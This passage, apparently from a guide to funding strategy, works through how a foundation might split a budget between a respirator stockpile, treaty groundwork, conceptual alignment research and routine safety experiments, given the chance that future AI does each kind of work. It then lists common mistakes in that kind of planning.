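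The values of *p* are invented, but the evidence in earlier sections suggests their order. The stockpile gets 10%, because robots might make enough respirators before anyone needs them. Treaty groundwork gets 20%, because most of it is slow persuasion, and AI will also help the treaty's opponents, so more AI work won't necessarily solve the problem. Conceptual alignment research gets 40%. Routine safety experiments get 90%, because they are often well specified and easy to check.

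| Work | *p* | Importance | (1 − *p*) × importance | Units | Units if *p* for conceptual research is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpile | 10% | 3 | 2.7 | 27 | 35.5 |
| Treaty groundwork | 20% | 4 | 3.2 | 32 | 42.1 |
| Conceptual alignment research | 40% | 6 | 3.6 | 36 | 15.8 |
| Routine safety experiments | 90% | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.6 |
| Total | | 18 | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |

If the foundation expected no AI help, it would give routine experiments 5/18 of the budget, or about 28 units. Because it does expect help, it gives them 5 and raises conceptual research from 33 units to 36, since AI is even more likely to take over the experiments than the conceptual research.

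The last column changes only *p* for conceptual research, from 40% to 80%. This lowers its score from 3.6 to 1.2, and it loses more than half its units. The other three gain in proportion to their scores, so most of the money goes to the stockpile and the treaty.

The foundation should check its highest values of *p* most carefully. Lowering *p* for routine experiments from 90% to 80% nearly doubles their share, from 5 units to 9.5, while raising *p* for the stockpile from 10% to 20% cuts its share only slightly, from 27 units to about 25.

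If other funders already spend 20 units on routine experiments, they exceed what the rule recommends for all funders combined. The foundation should then spend nothing on those experiments and divide its 100 units among the other three, with about 28 for the stockpile, 34 for the treaty and 38 for conceptual research.

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess only when people know little about a problem. When COVID appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing by itself, because neither sum could pay to deliver billions of doses. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Similarly, if equipment to verify the treaty costs 40 units and is useless until complete, spending 32 units on it would achieve nothing. The foundation should find another 8 or spend the money elsewhere.

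The foundation still has to decide when to spend each share. It may need to place an order for the stockpile this year because of the remaining lead time, while most of the routine experiments can wait. It should also revise *p* when it reviews whether AI's weaknesses have lasted.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Using *p* to rule topics out | Every topic with a high *p* gets nothing | Calculate its share, then subtract what others already fund |
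| Estimating *p* from ability alone | The estimate cites test scores, but nobody has asked who can use the model or when people need the result | Estimate access and timing as well |
| Counting AI's help twice | Importance scores fall whenever a better model comes out | Score importance as if AI never helped, and change only *p* |
| Waiting with no end date | The start date moves later after every new model | Set a latest start date now |
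| Planning for the wrong situation | A project meant for a world without AI help relies on that help to finish | Check whether people could finish it with today's AI |
| Keeping a favourite theory alive for later AI | Nobody can say who would continue it or what notes they would use | Give the notes to a current model and have an outsider judge the result |
| Building capacity indefinitely | The organisation grows every year but has nothing ready to use | Require some finished work each year |
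| Taking the numbers too literally | Staff argue over whether a topic should get 35 units or 36 | Recalculate with the highest and lowest *p* that anyone can defend |
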